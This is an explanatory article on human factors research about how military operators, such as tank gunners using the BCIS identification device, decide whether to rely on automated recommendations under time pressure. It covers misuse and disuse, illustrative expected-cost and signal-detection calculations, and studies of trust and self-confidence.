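# How military operators decide whether to use automated recommendations under time pressure

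## What the operator decides, and the two ways to get it wrong

Armed forces equip tank crews, radar operators and targeting staff with automated systems that classify what sensors have detected and, in some cases, recommend what to do about it. If the system leaves the final decision to the operator, the operator can act on the recommendation, look for more evidence first, or disregard it, and in combat may have only seconds to choose. Research in human factors psychology, the study of how people work with equipment, has found that people sometimes rely on machines they had reason to doubt and sometimes ignore machines that would have served them better.

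Suppose a tank gunner at night has a vehicle in his sight two kilometres away and cannot tell whose it is. His tank carries the Battlefield Combat Identification System (BCIS), which the US Army developed in the 1990s to keep its crews from firing on their own side. According to the Federation of American Scientists' reference entry *Battlefield Combat Identification System (BCIS)*, the device automatically sends an encrypted radio query to the vehicle when the gunner measures the range with his laser. A friendly vehicle with a working transponder (a radio that answers such queries) returns a coded reply, and the gunner gets the response "friend" in his sight or over the intercom. If no valid reply arrives, he gets "unknown", and the crew must go on with its ordinary engagement procedures. Defense Update's *Battlefield Identification System (BCIS)* (2004) reports that the exchange takes less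 than a second at ranges up to 5,500 metres and that the Pentagon scrapped the system in 2001.

Suppose the response is "unknown". The vehicle may be an enemy tank, a friendly tank with a broken transponder, an ally's vehicle that never had one, or a civilian lorry. The gunner can fire, hold fire, or check by studying the thermal image or asking by radio whether a friendly unit has strayed.

An operator deciding whether to shoot must also decide which source of evidence to act on. In *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse*, Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce (2002) call this the automation usage decision, a choice between relying on automation and relying on a manual or less advanced alternative. In combat the alternative is usually the operator's own judgment. In this literature, an aid is an automated system that gives a person information or a recommendation,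 which the person can reject. BCIS is a very small aid. A decision-support system is a much larger one, software that fuses data, ranks options or proposes targets. Both can be used for combat identification, which means establishing whether a detected person, vehicle or aircraft is friendly, hostile or neutral.

An observer cannot tell whether a gunner relied on the aid just by seeing him fire. Two gunners may fire at the same vehicle at the same moment, one because he relied on the aid and took "unknown" to mean "enemy", the other because he recognised the turret himself.

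### Four outcomes and how to judge them

"Unknown" becomes advice only when the crew has a rule for interpreting it. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Who Goes There* (1993), a study for the US Congress, ground troops under threat tend to treat an ambiguous target as hostile until something shows that it is friendly. For a gunner who follows that rule, "unknown" amounts to a recommendation to fire, and four outcomes are possible.

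| | The vehicle is hostile (advice right) | The vehicle is friendly (advice wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| **Gunner follows the advice and fires** | He destroys an enemy that could have fired on him | He hits his own side |
| **Gunner rejects the advice and holds** | He leaves an enemy free to fire first | He spares his own side |

Misuse means relying on automation when the alternative would have had the better *expected* result, and disuse means rejecting or neglecting automation when relying on it would have had the better expected result. Both definitions depend on what a person could have expected beforehand, whereas the table records what happened, so "misuse" and "disuse" would be the wrong labels for its top right and bottom left cells.

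Suppose every friendly vehicle in a gunner's sector carries a transponder, and the devices have worked all week. Rain and smoke have blurred his thermal image, and his commander has just reported an enemy column on the road he is watching. He gets an "unknown" reading for a vehicle there and fires. The vehicle was American, and shell fragments had cut its antenna ten minutes earlier. He was unlucky and the result is terrible, but he did not misuse the device, because relying on it was the better bet given everything a person in his seat could have known. In the next valley, another gunner knows that an allied battalion without transponders is passing through, so an "unknown" reading is almost no evidence that a vehicle is hostile. He has time to look but fires without looking, and by luck destroys an enemy tank. He did misuse the device, though nobody is likely to investigate.

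The operator's choice has to be judged by how well each option performs in conditions of that kind, given the information within the operator's reach. If it were judged by the operator's own opinion of the odds, relying on an aid because one overrated it would never count as misuse. Working out how well each option performs for the gunner, including the consequences of each mistake, takes some arithmetic.

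Misuse and disuse do not correspond one-to-one with the two ways of misidentifying a target, which are taking a friend or neutral for an enemy and taking an enemy for a friend. Either usage error can lead a gunner to kill friendly soldiers. He may do so through misuse if he reads too much into "unknown", or through disuse if he gets "friend" but trusts his eyes instead and fires.

Laboratory studies face a milder form of the same difficulty. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) reports experiments in which students searched photographs for a camouflaged soldier. It scores misuse as the chance that a participant erred when the aid had erred, and disuse as the chance that a participant erred when the aid was right. These scores are easy to compute, but they don't always match the definitions of misuse and disuse. If an aid is right 90 per cent of the time,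 a person alone is right only 60 per cent of the time, and the person can't spot the aid's mistakes, the best policy is always to follow the aid. Someone who does this errs every time the aid errs, and so gets the highest possible misuse score despite following the best policy available.

### Where the vocabulary came from

The terms "misuse" and "disuse" come from a 1997 review by Parasuraman and Riley. They defined misuse as overreliance on automation, which can lead to monitoring failures and biased decisions, and disuse as neglect or underuse of it. They argued that disuse commonly follows from false alarms, which often happen because designers set the alarm threshold without considering how rare the danger is. They used a third term, "abuse", for when designers and managers automate functions without due regard for the effect on human performance.

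Overreliance and underreliance have to be judged against a reference point. Dzindolet and colleagues, writing for the US Army Research Laboratory, took theirs from rational choice. In their account, a rational decision maker relies on an aid or ignores it, depending on which maximises gains or minimises losses.

The background to the Army's interest in such questions was the 1991 Gulf War, in which friendly fire killed 35 of the 148 Americans who died in combat, or 24 per cent. Military writers had usually assumed a share of about 2 per cent. The Office of Technology Assessment argued that this older figure had always been too low. It also noted that all the American friendly-fire casualties in the Gulf were among land forces, and that direct-fire weapons such as tanks caused an unusually high share of the incidents. Aircraft had carried question-and-answer identification since the Second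 World War, but tanks had not. *Fratricide* (Larsen, 1994), a monograph by an Army major, describes BCIS as the first identification friend-or-foe device that the US Army used.

A device at the gun could help only with misidentified targets, to which the congressional study attributes 26 per cent of 58 direct-fire incidents from the Second World War, Korea and Vietnam. It attributes 45 per cent to failures of coordination. Dzindolet (2001), in *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems*, describes two interrogation devices, one using microwaves and one a laser, and says the hoped-for fall in friendly-fire losses depends on gunners relying on them appropriately.

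Hall Beck of Appalachian State University, Mary Dzindolet of Cameron University and Linda Pierce of the Army Research Laboratory spent years studying whether gunners would do so. Dzindolet and colleagues cite a 1985 analysis in which Sorkin and Woods found that the alarm setting at which a monitoring aid performs best by itself is not the one at which aid and operator perform best together, so better hardware alone would not have settled the matter. They also suggest that disuse may be the larger problem in combat, where the stakes are so high that operators will put in the effort themselves and rely less on an aid. Some Gulf War soldiers said in interviews that they had switched their automated systems off, which is consistent with this suggestion. It remained a conjecture, though, because participants in the group's own experiments were playing only for cafeteria coupons or extra course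 credit.

Beck and colleagues then sorted the causes of misuse and disuse into three types. In a recognition error, the operator does not realise that both an automated and a manual option are available. In an appraisal error, the operator misjudges how useful one or both options are. In an action error, the operator knowingly picks the option with the lower expected outcome. Later work from Beck's university renamed the action error an intent error, and *The Impact of S1 Versus S2 Thinking on Automation Usage Decisions* (Cornelius, 2015) uses that term for a simulated firing task.

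Recognition errors are the simplest of these. A gunner makes one when he forgets under fire that his tank has an interrogator, and a radar operator makes one when he treats a label on the screen as fact and forgets that he could question it. Design can prevent the gunner's error. BCIS sends its query along with the laser ranging, so a gunner who takes the range cannot forget to send it. Design does little for the radar operator, who no longer sees that he has a choice. Appraisal and intent errors need other remedies, because reminding an operator that the aid exists will not help if he has already considered it and decided against it.

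### Neighbouring ideas

Writers often confuse misuse and disuse with several related terms. Automation bias, which Mosier and Skitka described in 1996, means using an automated cue instead of seeking out and weighing the evidence oneself. It describes how an operator thinks, whereas misuse is a judgment about the operator's choice. The shortcut is often sound, as Dzindolet and colleagues point out, and with two seconds left it may be the best option. An operator can also weigh all the evidence carefully but overrate the aid, and so misuse it without automation bias.

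The shortcut can fail in two ways. A commission error is acting on wrong automated advice. The Army report opens with an example from civil aviation. In December 1995, the crew of an American Airlines Boeing 757 descending towards Cali, Colombia, picked the first radio beacon that the flight computer listed. That beacon was at Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards it and hit a mountain. An omission error is failing to act because the automation gave no warning.

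Algorithm aversion is one cause of disuse, much as automation bias is one cause of misuse. It is a preference for human judgment over algorithmic advice, even when the advice is better. Disuse can also result from fatigue, forgetfulness or the bother of switching a system on. Some disuse has nothing to do with algorithms. In one experiment by Dzindolet's group, participants also refused help from a human partner because they felt obliged to rely on themselves.

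Trust is an attitude and reliance is behaviour, and each can occur without the other. A gunner who distrusts his identification device may still rely on it in fog, because he trusts his eyes even less. On a clear day he may trust the device but not need it. Trust is useful when it is calibrated, meaning that how far an operator trusts an aid matches how reliable it is in the current conditions. Researchers who study alarms use "reliance" more narrowly, to mean not acting while the aid is silent, and call acting on an alarm "compliance".

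Deciding to use an aid also differs from deciding how closely to watch it. Drzakowski (2005), in *The Effects of Person and Machine Characteristics on Operator Use and Monitoring*, treats these as successive decisions, since only someone who has chosen to use the system must decide how closely to monitor it. In her simulation, 253 undergraduates searched X-ray images of luggage for guns and knives and could call on an automatic screener. Trust in the screener and feelings towards it affected both decisions. The distinction matters in the grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which Lee and See (2004) cite in *Trust in Automation* as a case of flawed partnership. Using an automated navigation system was an ordinary choice, but the crew failed to step in after it malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours. An operator who leaves an air-defence system in an automatic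 mode also has a great deal to monitor, while a gunner with a one-second query has almost nothing.

### What makes a decision time-critical

Most of this would apply equally to a doctor using a diagnostic program, but combat adds time pressure. A decision is time-critical when waiting itself makes the outcome worse and the operator will soon lose the chance to check the recommendation.

Both conditions hold for tank crews. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the Army trained them to fire within ten seconds of detecting a target, and good crews managed it in six. A one-second check therefore uses between a tenth and a sixth of that time. Evidence from the Second World War, exercises and tests indicated that the tank that fired first had a substantial advantage.

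How long an operator has to check depends on the weapon and the task. The crew of a Vulcan, a short-range anti-aircraft gun, cannot engage a jet until it is almost overhead, and in air-defence training the crews of the shortest-range weapons made the most identification errors. A target at longer range is harder to recognise, but the crew may have more time to try. A pilot patrolling a wide area can let an unidentified aircraft pass because other fighters and missile crews behind him will have another chance to identify it. A pilot defending an aircraft carrier has much less freedom to do this, because a single attacker that gets through can disable the ship.

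Operators may also think they have less time than they do. In many of the Gulf War incidents, a crew fired quickly although it was in no imminent danger and could have taken more time. In one near miss, a group of American tanks had radio confirmation that every vehicle of a neighbouring unit was behind them. They destroyed two Iraqi T-55 tanks that crossed in front of them. Minutes later, two armoured vehicles belonging to the neighbouring unit's scouts appeared, heading the same way as the T-55s. A gunner noticed that their wheels glowed on his thermal sight, as those of US infantry fighting vehicles do, and called out to hold fire.

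## When using the aid is the better choice

Whether a gunner should act on an "unknown" reading depends on how likely the vehicle is to be hostile and how serious each possible mistake would be. In decision theory, an option's expected loss is the severity of each bad outcome multiplied by its probability, added up over all the bad outcomes, and the best option is the one with the lowest expected loss. This gunner can either rely on the aid, which means firing as soon as he reads "unknown", or check first.

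The prior probability, or base rate, is the share of contacts in the sector that are hostile. This aid's warning is the "unknown" reading. Its hit rate is the share of hostile vehicles that set off the warning, and its false-alarm rate is the share of friendly vehicles that do. A gunner also risks being attacked while checking.

### What an "unknown" reading is worth

The example below uses invented numbers. Suppose that 70 per cent of the contacts in a sector are enemy vehicles. None carries a transponder that the device can recognise, so the gunner always gets "unknown" for them. He also gets it for 10 per cent of friendly vehicles, whose transponders have failed. Out of 1,000 contacts, 700 enemies and 30 of the 300 friends would give him an "unknown" reading. He would be facing an enemy in 700 cases out of 730, a probability of 0.959. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability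 in the light of new evidence, gives the same answer:

P(enemy | "unknown") = (prior × hit rate) ÷ [prior × hit rate + (1 − prior) × false-alarm rate]

= (0.7 × 1) ÷ (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.1) = 0.959

Now allies without transponders join the operation, and 60 per cent of friendly vehicles produce an "unknown" reading. The gunner gets this reading from 700 enemies and 180 friends, so the probability that an "unknown" vehicle is an enemy falls to 0.795, even though the device works as it did before. Armies have had to consider this problem. GAO's *Combat Identification Systems* (1995), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, criticised Army and Navy systems that could cost more than $4 billion but would recognise only friends with compatible equipment.

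The base rate matters just as much. On a quieter road, where only 20 per cent of contacts are enemies, the same device with a 10 per cent false-alarm rate gives a probability of 0.714 that an "unknown" vehicle is hostile, not the 0.9 that the false-alarm rate might suggest. This arithmetic underlies Parasuraman and Riley's warning about false alarms when danger is rare.

### Firing at once or checking first

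Suppose that hitting a friend costs 9 units and losing one's own vehicle costs 5. A check takes five seconds and settles the vehicle's identity for certain. During those seconds an enemy has a 2 per cent chance each second of striking first and destroying the gunner's vehicle, which comes to 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6 per cent, over the whole check. If the gunner fires first, he destroys his target. The expected costs are then:

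Firing at once = P(friend | "unknown") × cost of hitting a friend

Checking first = P(enemy | "unknown") × chance of being struck during the check × cost of losing one's own vehicle

| Expected cost | 10% of friends give "unknown" | 60% of friends give "unknown" |
|---|---|---|
| **Fire at once** | 0.37 | 1.84 |
| **Check first, 2% risk a second** | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| **Check first, 10% risk a second** | 1.96 | 1.63 |

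At the lower risk, a gunner who gets an "unknown" reading does slightly better to fire when most friends have working transponders, but far better to check once the allies have arrived. A gunner who keeps firing at "unknown" contacts after that is misusing the aid, and the expected loss is almost five times that of checking.

Raising the risk to 10 per cent a second changes which mistake causes the greater loss. With working transponders, a gunner who insists on checking for himself now incurs a loss of 1.96 instead of 0.37, and this needless checking is disuse. With the allies present, checking is still slightly better. Given the losses assumed here, firing is better once the probability of an enemy exceeds 0.949 at the lower risk or 0.815 at the higher one.

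A quicker check can also change which choice is better. With working transponders and a 2 per cent risk, a three-second check would have an expected loss of 0.28, which is lower than that of firing. At a 10 per cent risk, even a one-second check would have an expected loss of 0.48, which is higher than that of firing.

### What each mistake does to exposure and delay

In the sector where most transponders work, a hundred gunners who each fired immediately at one "unknown" contact would hit about four friendly vehicles. If they all checked first, they would hit none, but each would be exposed for five more seconds, and about nine would lose their own vehicles at the lower risk, or about 39 at the higher. After the allies arrive, firing immediately would hit about 20 friendly vehicles, while checking would lose eight of the gunners' own at the lower risk and 33 at the higher.

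In this example, misuse is quick and shifts the danger from the gunner to his own side, while disuse is slow and leaves him open to attack. This pattern depends on what the aid recommends. A gunner who wrongly distrusts a "friend" reading and fires is also disusing the aid, but he loses no time and endangers friendly soldiers instead of himself. If an enemy has acquired a working transponder, a gunner who misuses the aid by relying on "friend" without good reason holds his fire and gives the enemy time to shoot at him.

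Some experimental evidence fits the arithmetic. In *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, a thesis on an identification aid for the M16A2 rifle, the aid's reliability affected how many friendly targets participants engaged but had no significant effect on how many threats they missed. A fault that changes only the aid's reading for friends should mainly lead to fire on friends, as it does in the worked example. Using the aid did not lengthen participants' reaction times enough to matter in practice.

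### Why the most accurate aid need not make the best team

The example treats the gunner's own check as perfect. Usually he sees a blurred shape that looks somewhat like an enemy tank, and he has to decide whether the likeness is close enough. Signal detection theory describes such a judgment by its sensitivity and its cutoff. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well a person or device can tell enemies from friends. It measures the distance between the average evidence from an enemy and from a friend, in standard deviations, so a d′ of 0 means guessing. The cutoff is the strength of evidence at which the person decides "enemy". Moving the cutoff doesn't change sensitivity. Raising it means mistaking fewer friends for enemies but missing more enemies, and lowering it does the opposite.

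Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, give the formula for the best cutoff. It is a likelihood ratio, β*, the number of times likelier the evidence must be to come from an enemy than from a friend before the person should decide "enemy". If correct decisions cost nothing, it is:

β* = [(1 − p) ÷ p] × (cost of taking a friend for an enemy ÷ cost of taking an enemy for a friend)

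Here p is the probability that the contact is hostile, updated using Bayes' rule after the aid gives its reading. The reading should therefore shift the gunner's cutoff, and he should then decide by comparing what he sees with that cutoff. Suppose that a glance takes no time and that a missed enemy always destroys his vehicle. When most transponders work, he should hold fire after an "unknown" reading only if what he sees is at least about 13 times more likely to come from a friend than from an enemy. After the allies arrive, about twice as likely is enough.

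Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analysed automatic monitors that alert a human monitor, as on airliners and in power-plant control rooms. How well the two perform together depends heavily on how the person responds to alarms, so the alarm threshold that is best for the machine alone is not the best for the pair, though designers usually choose it. They concluded that designers could achieve large gains by adjusting the threshold to the operator's workload.

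A second invented example shows how the best setting for an aid depends on the operator's workload. Of 100 contacts an hour, 10 are enemies and 90 are friends. At a strict setting, the aid flags 7 enemies and 5 friends; at a loose setting, it flags 9 enemies and 25 friends. Working alone, the aid makes 8 errors at the strict setting and 26 at the loose one, so the strict setting is better. If an operator can check 40 flags an hour and always identifies them correctly, the loose setting is better because the team misses 1 enemy instead of 3. If the operator has time for only 10 checks and picks flags at random, the strict setting is better again because he finds about 6 enemies instead of fewer than 3.

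The joint sensitivity of an operator and an aid is less than the sum of their separate sensitivities. Meyer and Kuchar calculated the highest joint sensitivity (d′) that a person and a two-valued aid can reach. If each has a d′ of 1, the maximum is about 1.3. If the person's d′ stays at 1 and the aid's is 2, the maximum is about 2.06, so the person adds almost nothing. If the aid's is 0.5, the maximum is about 1.08, so the aid adds almost nothing. The calculation assumes that the person gives the aid's output exactly the right weight and that the two draw on independent evidence. Smoke that degraded both the gunner's sight and the aid's sensor would violate the second assumption and lower the maximum.

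When either the operator or the aid is much more accurate than the other, fairly small errors in how much weight the operator gives the aid can make the pair perform worse than the better one alone. This happens when the operator relies too heavily on a weak aid or second-guesses a strong one.

Weighing each recommendation also takes time. *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (Lehner, Mullin and Cohen, 2013) describes a case in which an aid is right 70 per cent of the time and its user 60 per cent. The user considers every recommendation and accepts half of them, but cannot tell good advice from bad. After spending time on the advice, he gets only 40 per cent of the remaining problems right. Together, the user and the aid are right 55 per cent of the time, less often than either would be alone.

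Being able to spot bad advice helps, but the user has to be good at it. If the user accepts 70 per cent of the correct recommendations and 30 per cent of the wrong ones, the team is right 66 per cent of the time, which is less than if the user accepted every recommendation. In another case, the aid is right only 55 per cent of the time, but the user accepts 90 per cent of its correct advice and 10 per cent of its wrong advice. That team is right 68 per cent of the time, more often than either the user or the aid alone.

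Lehner and colleagues conclude that a user who cannot tell when the aid is likely to fail should either routinely follow it or routinely ignore it. Selective use becomes worthwhile if the gunner knows, for example, that an allied battalion without transponders is in the next valley, because he can then tell when the aid is likely to fail. He can learn this before the shooting starts, when thinking about the aid does not leave him exposed.

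### How far aided people fall short

Researchers can use these formulas to calculate how well people could have done with an aid, then compare that with how well they did. *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) reports three experiments with 113 participants, who judged whether speckled images contained more orange or more blue. An aid that was right 93 per cent of the time gave its answer first. The experimenters told participants how reliable it was and gave them feedback after every trial.

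In the first experiment, the aid raised the share of orange images that participants correctly identified from 82 to 90 per cent, and lowered the share of blue images that they called orange from 14 to 10 per cent. Copying the aid every time would have raised the first figure to about 93 per cent and lowered the second to about 7. Across the three experiments, the aid raised participants' d′ by 0.54 on average, and the best possible use of its two-valued answers would have added a further 0.69, so participants gained less than half of the available improvement. They moved their cutoffs in the direction of the aid's answer, but only about half as far as they should have. Scoring correct answers with points, introduced in the third experiment, made little difference.

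People have shown the same shortfall in other tasks. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* replicated the poor use of an aid in a security search. *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (2024) found that the joint performance of people and the aid came closest to the least efficient strategies tested.

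More reliable aids do not close the gap between how well people perform with an aid and how well they could. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley compared aids that were right 60, 85 and 96 per cent of the time. Only the better two improved people's discrimination, yet people came closer to the optimum as the aid got worse. *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* (2018), a doctoral thesis, explains that the best strategy with a poor aid is close to ignoring it, so people who underuse every aid look efficient with a bad one. *Leaving money on the table* (2025) tested 127 participants and varied both the aid's reliability and the task's difficulty. Participants fell furthest short when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest, which is when they had most to gain from the aid.

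These results suggest that disuse is the usual error with a good aid, while misuse occurs with poor ones. In the experiments that Meyer and Kuchar review, people gave too little weight to valid aids and too much to worthless ones, and some kept responding to warnings that were unrelated to the state of the system.

It is less clear why people fall short. Two explanations fitted the 2017 results about equally well: participants moved their cutoffs too little, or they deferred to the aid entirely on some trials and ignored it on the others. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) varied the difficulty of a numerical task to distinguish between them, and a mixture of both fitted best. How people perceive an aid's reliability probably also contributes.

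The size of the shortfall in the 2017 experiments is not a reliable guide to its size in a tank, because participants could look at each image for as long as they liked, the two kinds of error counted equally, and nobody was in danger.

### Where the model breaks down

Nobody can measure during a battle what share of the contacts in a gunner's sector are hostile. With working transponders and a 2 per cent risk, firing at once is the better choice only if that share is at least 65 per cent. If a gunner assumes 70 per cent but the true figure is 60 per cent, checking is better, with an expected loss of 0.45 against 0.56 for firing. This error does little harm because the two options have similar expected losses near the break-even point. Larger errors are more serious, especially if everyone makes them in the same direction.

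There is some evidence that people treat an unidentified person as hostile. Scimex's *Unidentified bystanders in warzones are seen as guilty until proven innocent* (2024) summarises a study by Scott Danielson, in which about a quarter of American participants supported a military strike that would kill a civilian. When the bystander was described as "unidentified", 53 per cent supported it. Danielson attributes the difference to people assuming that an unidentified person is an enemy. Answering a survey is very different from aiming a gun, but a gunner who made the same assumption would treat "unknown" as evidence of hostility even where most contacts were friendly or civilian.

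The cost figures are harder to defend than the probabilities. *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*, a Canadian defence research report (Bryant and Smith, 2011), lists effects of friendly fire that range from casualties and lost equipment to hesitation, loss of confidence in leaders and strain on coalitions. The Office of Technology Assessment describes one such strain from the Gulf War, when missiles from American A-10 aircraft killed nine British soldiers in their armoured vehicles and caused a political controversy in Britain. Harm to civilians can be unlawful as well as politically disastrous, as the modelling report *Representing the Human Decision Maker in Combat Identification* notes. An expected-cost model lets a large enough benefit outweigh any harm, but a legal prohibition does not allow that trade-off.

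A commander can avoid some of this difficulty by comparing the two errors instead of putting a value on each. With the allies present and a 2 per cent risk, firing at once would be right only for someone who thought hitting a friendly vehicle was less than 0.37 times as bad as losing his own. Hardly any army would think so, so the case for checking doesn't need exact figures. When most transponders work, the break-even ratio is about 2.2, and reasonable people could disagree about whether to check. Meyer and Kuchar assume that the operator's gains and losses match those of the whole system, but the gunner may disagree with his army because he is in the vehicle that is at risk during the check.

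A check may also leave the question unsettled. Bryant and Smith gave 24 people a simulated hand-held map of friendly positions and had them play infantry soldiers. When the map lagged ten seconds behind the real movements, participants fired on friends significantly more often, even if the experimenters had warned them about the delay. If a check can leave the gunner with a wrong answer, the decision to make it has to account for the friends he may still hit and the enemies he may let go.

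The most serious problem is an opponent who understands the system. Bayes' rule uses hit and false-alarm rates from past experience, and an enemy can deliberately change them. Suppose that most friendly transponders are working and 5 per cent of enemy vehicles carry captured ones. A "friend" reading, which used to be conclusive, now comes from an enemy about 11 per cent of the time. Encryption makes replies harder to fake, but the enemy might jam the genuine ones. If no friendly reply gets through, every contact reads "unknown", and the probability that it is hostile drops back to the prior of 0.7.

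The enemy also chooses when to do these things, so a device that has worked all week may fail at the start of an attack. The risk of being struck during a check depends partly on the gunner's habits. If the enemy learns that crews always look before firing, it can plan on having five seconds, and the risk will be higher than when the crews adopted the rule.

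## How operators judge the aid against themselves

Operators who remember that an aid is available still have to decide whether it is better than their own judgment. Dzindolet and colleagues describe this appraisal as operators comparing how reliable they think the aid is with how reliable they think they would be without it. The researchers call the result the aid's perceived utility, which is high when operators rate the aid above themselves. Appraisal errors lead to misuse when operators overestimate the aid's utility and to disuse when they underestimate it.

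### Two estimates and a comparison

Operators don't know what share of contacts they or the aid would identify correctly in the conditions at hand, so they estimate both. The aid's perceived utility is its estimated accuracy minus the operator's estimated accuracy when working alone. An operator who acts on perceived utility picks the less accurate source whenever the estimates rank the two in the wrong order.

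Calibrated trust in an aid does not guarantee good use, because the operator also has to judge his own accuracy. If an aid is right 80 per cent of the time and a gunner 70 per cent, the gunner should follow the aid. But if he believes that the aid is right 75 per cent of the time and that he is right 78 per cent of the time, he will go by his own eyes. These two small errors turn the aid's 10-point lead into a 3-point deficit in his mind. A second gunner with the same aid and the same accuracy could overrate both by 15 points and still make the right choice. A third could correctly put the aid at 80 per cent and still reject it because he puts himself at 85.

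Dzindolet and colleagues argue that making an aid more reliable increases its use only if operators come to rate it above themselves. They offer this as one reason why people relied more on the more reliable of two systems in some of the experiments they review, while reliability made no difference in others.

A single percentage for the device is a simplification, because its "friend" and "unknown" readings can deserve very different amounts of trust. The gunner needs to know how far to trust the particular reading he has.

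### What goes into each estimate

Before operators have used an aid, they can judge it only by its reputation, their view of machines in general, and any reliability figure in the manual or briefing. Later they can also consider the errors they have seen and any feedback on results. The psychologist Bonnie Muir proposed in 1987 that people come to trust automation much as they come to trust one another, by finding it predictable and dependable and then having faith that it will cope with new situations. Cohen, Parasuraman and Freeman (1998) instead defined trust as the user's estimate of the probability that the system is right in a given situation. This definition suits combat identification better, because the same device can work very well in one place and be almost worthless in another. Neither account treats trust as pure calculation. *Trusted Partners*, a report from Georgetown University's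 technology policy centre CSET, lists emotion, personality and culture among the influences on trust in machines, alongside past experience and the situation.

Operators judge their own ability by their training and record, and by how clear the case in front of them looks. Apparent clarity is some guide to accuracy. Bryant (2009), in *Combat Identification (15au)*, the closing report of a Canadian defence research project, describes an experiment in which 28 reservists patrolled a simulated village and decided whether the soldiers they met were friendly, neutral or hostile. When hostile soldiers had more numerous or more conspicuous identifying features, the reservists recognised them more accurately and were also more confident. When warned beforehand to expect a general threat, the reservists reported more hostile contacts but were not significantly better at recognising real ones, and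 they misidentified marginally more friends and neutrals. They were also somewhat less confident in their correct identifications when they had not been expecting an enemy. A soldier's confidence can therefore come partly from the briefing rather than from what he sees.

An operator's confidence in his own judgment should also depend on which mistake he is more likely to make. Bryant and Smith (2009), in *Impact of Uncertain Cues on Combat Identification Judgments*, studied how people identify friends and enemies when the usual distinguishing features become unreliable. As Bryant summarises the results, participants shot more friends when friends might have a conspicuous feature normally associated with the enemy. When the enemy's features were uncertain, participants missed more enemies but did not shoot more friends. A soldier working beside an ally with unfamiliar equipment should therefore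 be less confident when he identifies someone as an enemy, even if his overall accuracy has barely changed.

Dzindolet and colleagues cite research showing that people exaggerate their contribution to group work, overestimate how much they can finish in a given time and enter negotiations overconfident. They infer that operators will also overrate their own manual performance. That inference comes from other tasks, but their own experiments give it some support. In one, 23 per cent of participants justified rejecting the aid by writing that they trusted it less than themselves. In another, disuse fell when participants received feedback on the aid's superior performance, whether after each slide or at the end of the session.

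How operators compare themselves with the aid also affects how hard they work. According to Dzindolet and colleagues, people who think an aid is much better than they are may feel that their own effort is unnecessary, as members of a group do when they leave the work to an able colleague. An operator who therefore looks less carefully gathers weaker evidence and has less basis for rejecting the aid's recommendation when it is wrong.

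Few studies of soldiers have varied both the soldier's own ability and the aid's reliability. Kogler (2003), in *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, degraded both infantrymen's vision and the reliability of their rifle aid. The study had twelve soldiers, too few to show how individuals weigh their own judgment against the aid's.

### High expectations and visible errors

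In one experiment by Dzindolet's group, participants were about to search 200 slides of Fort Sill, an Army base in Oklahoma, for a camouflaged soldier. The experimenters told half of them that they would see a computer routine's decision about each slide before making their own. The other half expected to see the previous participant's decisions. The instructions warned both groups that their aid was not perfect. On average, participants predicted that the computer would make 14.19 errors and the human 46.17, equivalent to 93 and 77 per cent accuracy on a task where guessing would give 50.

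Dzindolet and colleagues call this a bias towards automation. It is a belief about machines, not the mental shortcut called automation bias. The human in their comparison was another participant, not a trained observer, so the gap may partly reflect a low opinion of amateurs. They also note that Halpin, Johnson and Thornberry found negative expectations of automation in 1973. People's expectations of a machine they have never used probably vary with the period and the kind of machine.

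Operators who expect an aid to perform well can lose a lot of trust in it when it makes errors. Suppose a participant predicts that her aid will make 15 errors over the 200 slides, but it makes 30 and she makes 46. If she judges the aid against her prediction and not against her own performance, she will reject the more accurate source. Her own errors may lower her opinion of herself less, because she can attribute each one to a hard slide or a moment's inattention.

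*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies in which students at Cameron University did the same search task. The students at first considered the aid trustworthy. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even a reliable aid unless the experimenters had explained why it might err. The explanation increased both trust and reliance, even when the aid did not deserve the trust.

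The way the aid worked suggests why. It detected patches of contrast that might be a human being, so a pattern of light and shade could cause an error. Knowing this helps an operator understand an error, but not estimate how often errors occur. An explanation improves his appraisal of the aid if it helps him recognise when the aid is likely to be wrong. For example, it helps to tell a gunner where the allies without transponders are. He gains little from learning that the device fails when a transponder's antenna is damaged, because he cannot see the antenna at two kilometres.

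### Trust relative to self-confidence

The best-known evidence that people compare their trust in automation with their self-confidence comes from a simulated orange juice factory. In experiments that Lee and Moray published in 1992 and 1994, participants ran a pasteurisation plant for two hours a day over three days. They could run each of its three subsystems by hand or leave it to an automatic controller, and could easily switch at any time. One subsystem failed from time to time. At the end of each session, participants rated their trust in the automation and their confidence in controlling the plant manually.

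Participants generally used automatic control when their trust in it exceeded their self-confidence, and manual control otherwise. Neither rating alone was enough to predict their choice. A participant with moderate trust in a controller might use it if they doubted their own skill, while another with the same trust but more self-confidence might take over. Individuals also differed strongly, with some leaning towards manual control and others towards automation.

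According to Dzindolet and colleagues, once Lee and Moray's participants had assigned a subsystem to manual or automatic control, they usually left it there for the rest of the session, even after failures. Muir had predicted that trust would drop sharply after a failure and recover slowly as the system ran without error, so one might have expected participants to switch often.

Inertia could explain that, since Dzindolet and colleagues point out elsewhere in their report that the effort of switching can keep people in the mode they started with. Switching in the plant was easy, however, which weakens the explanation. The faulty subsystem also failed under both manual and automatic control, so its failures gave operators no clear reason to switch. Staying in the same mode may have been sensible, and the result does not prove that people ignore evidence about an aid.

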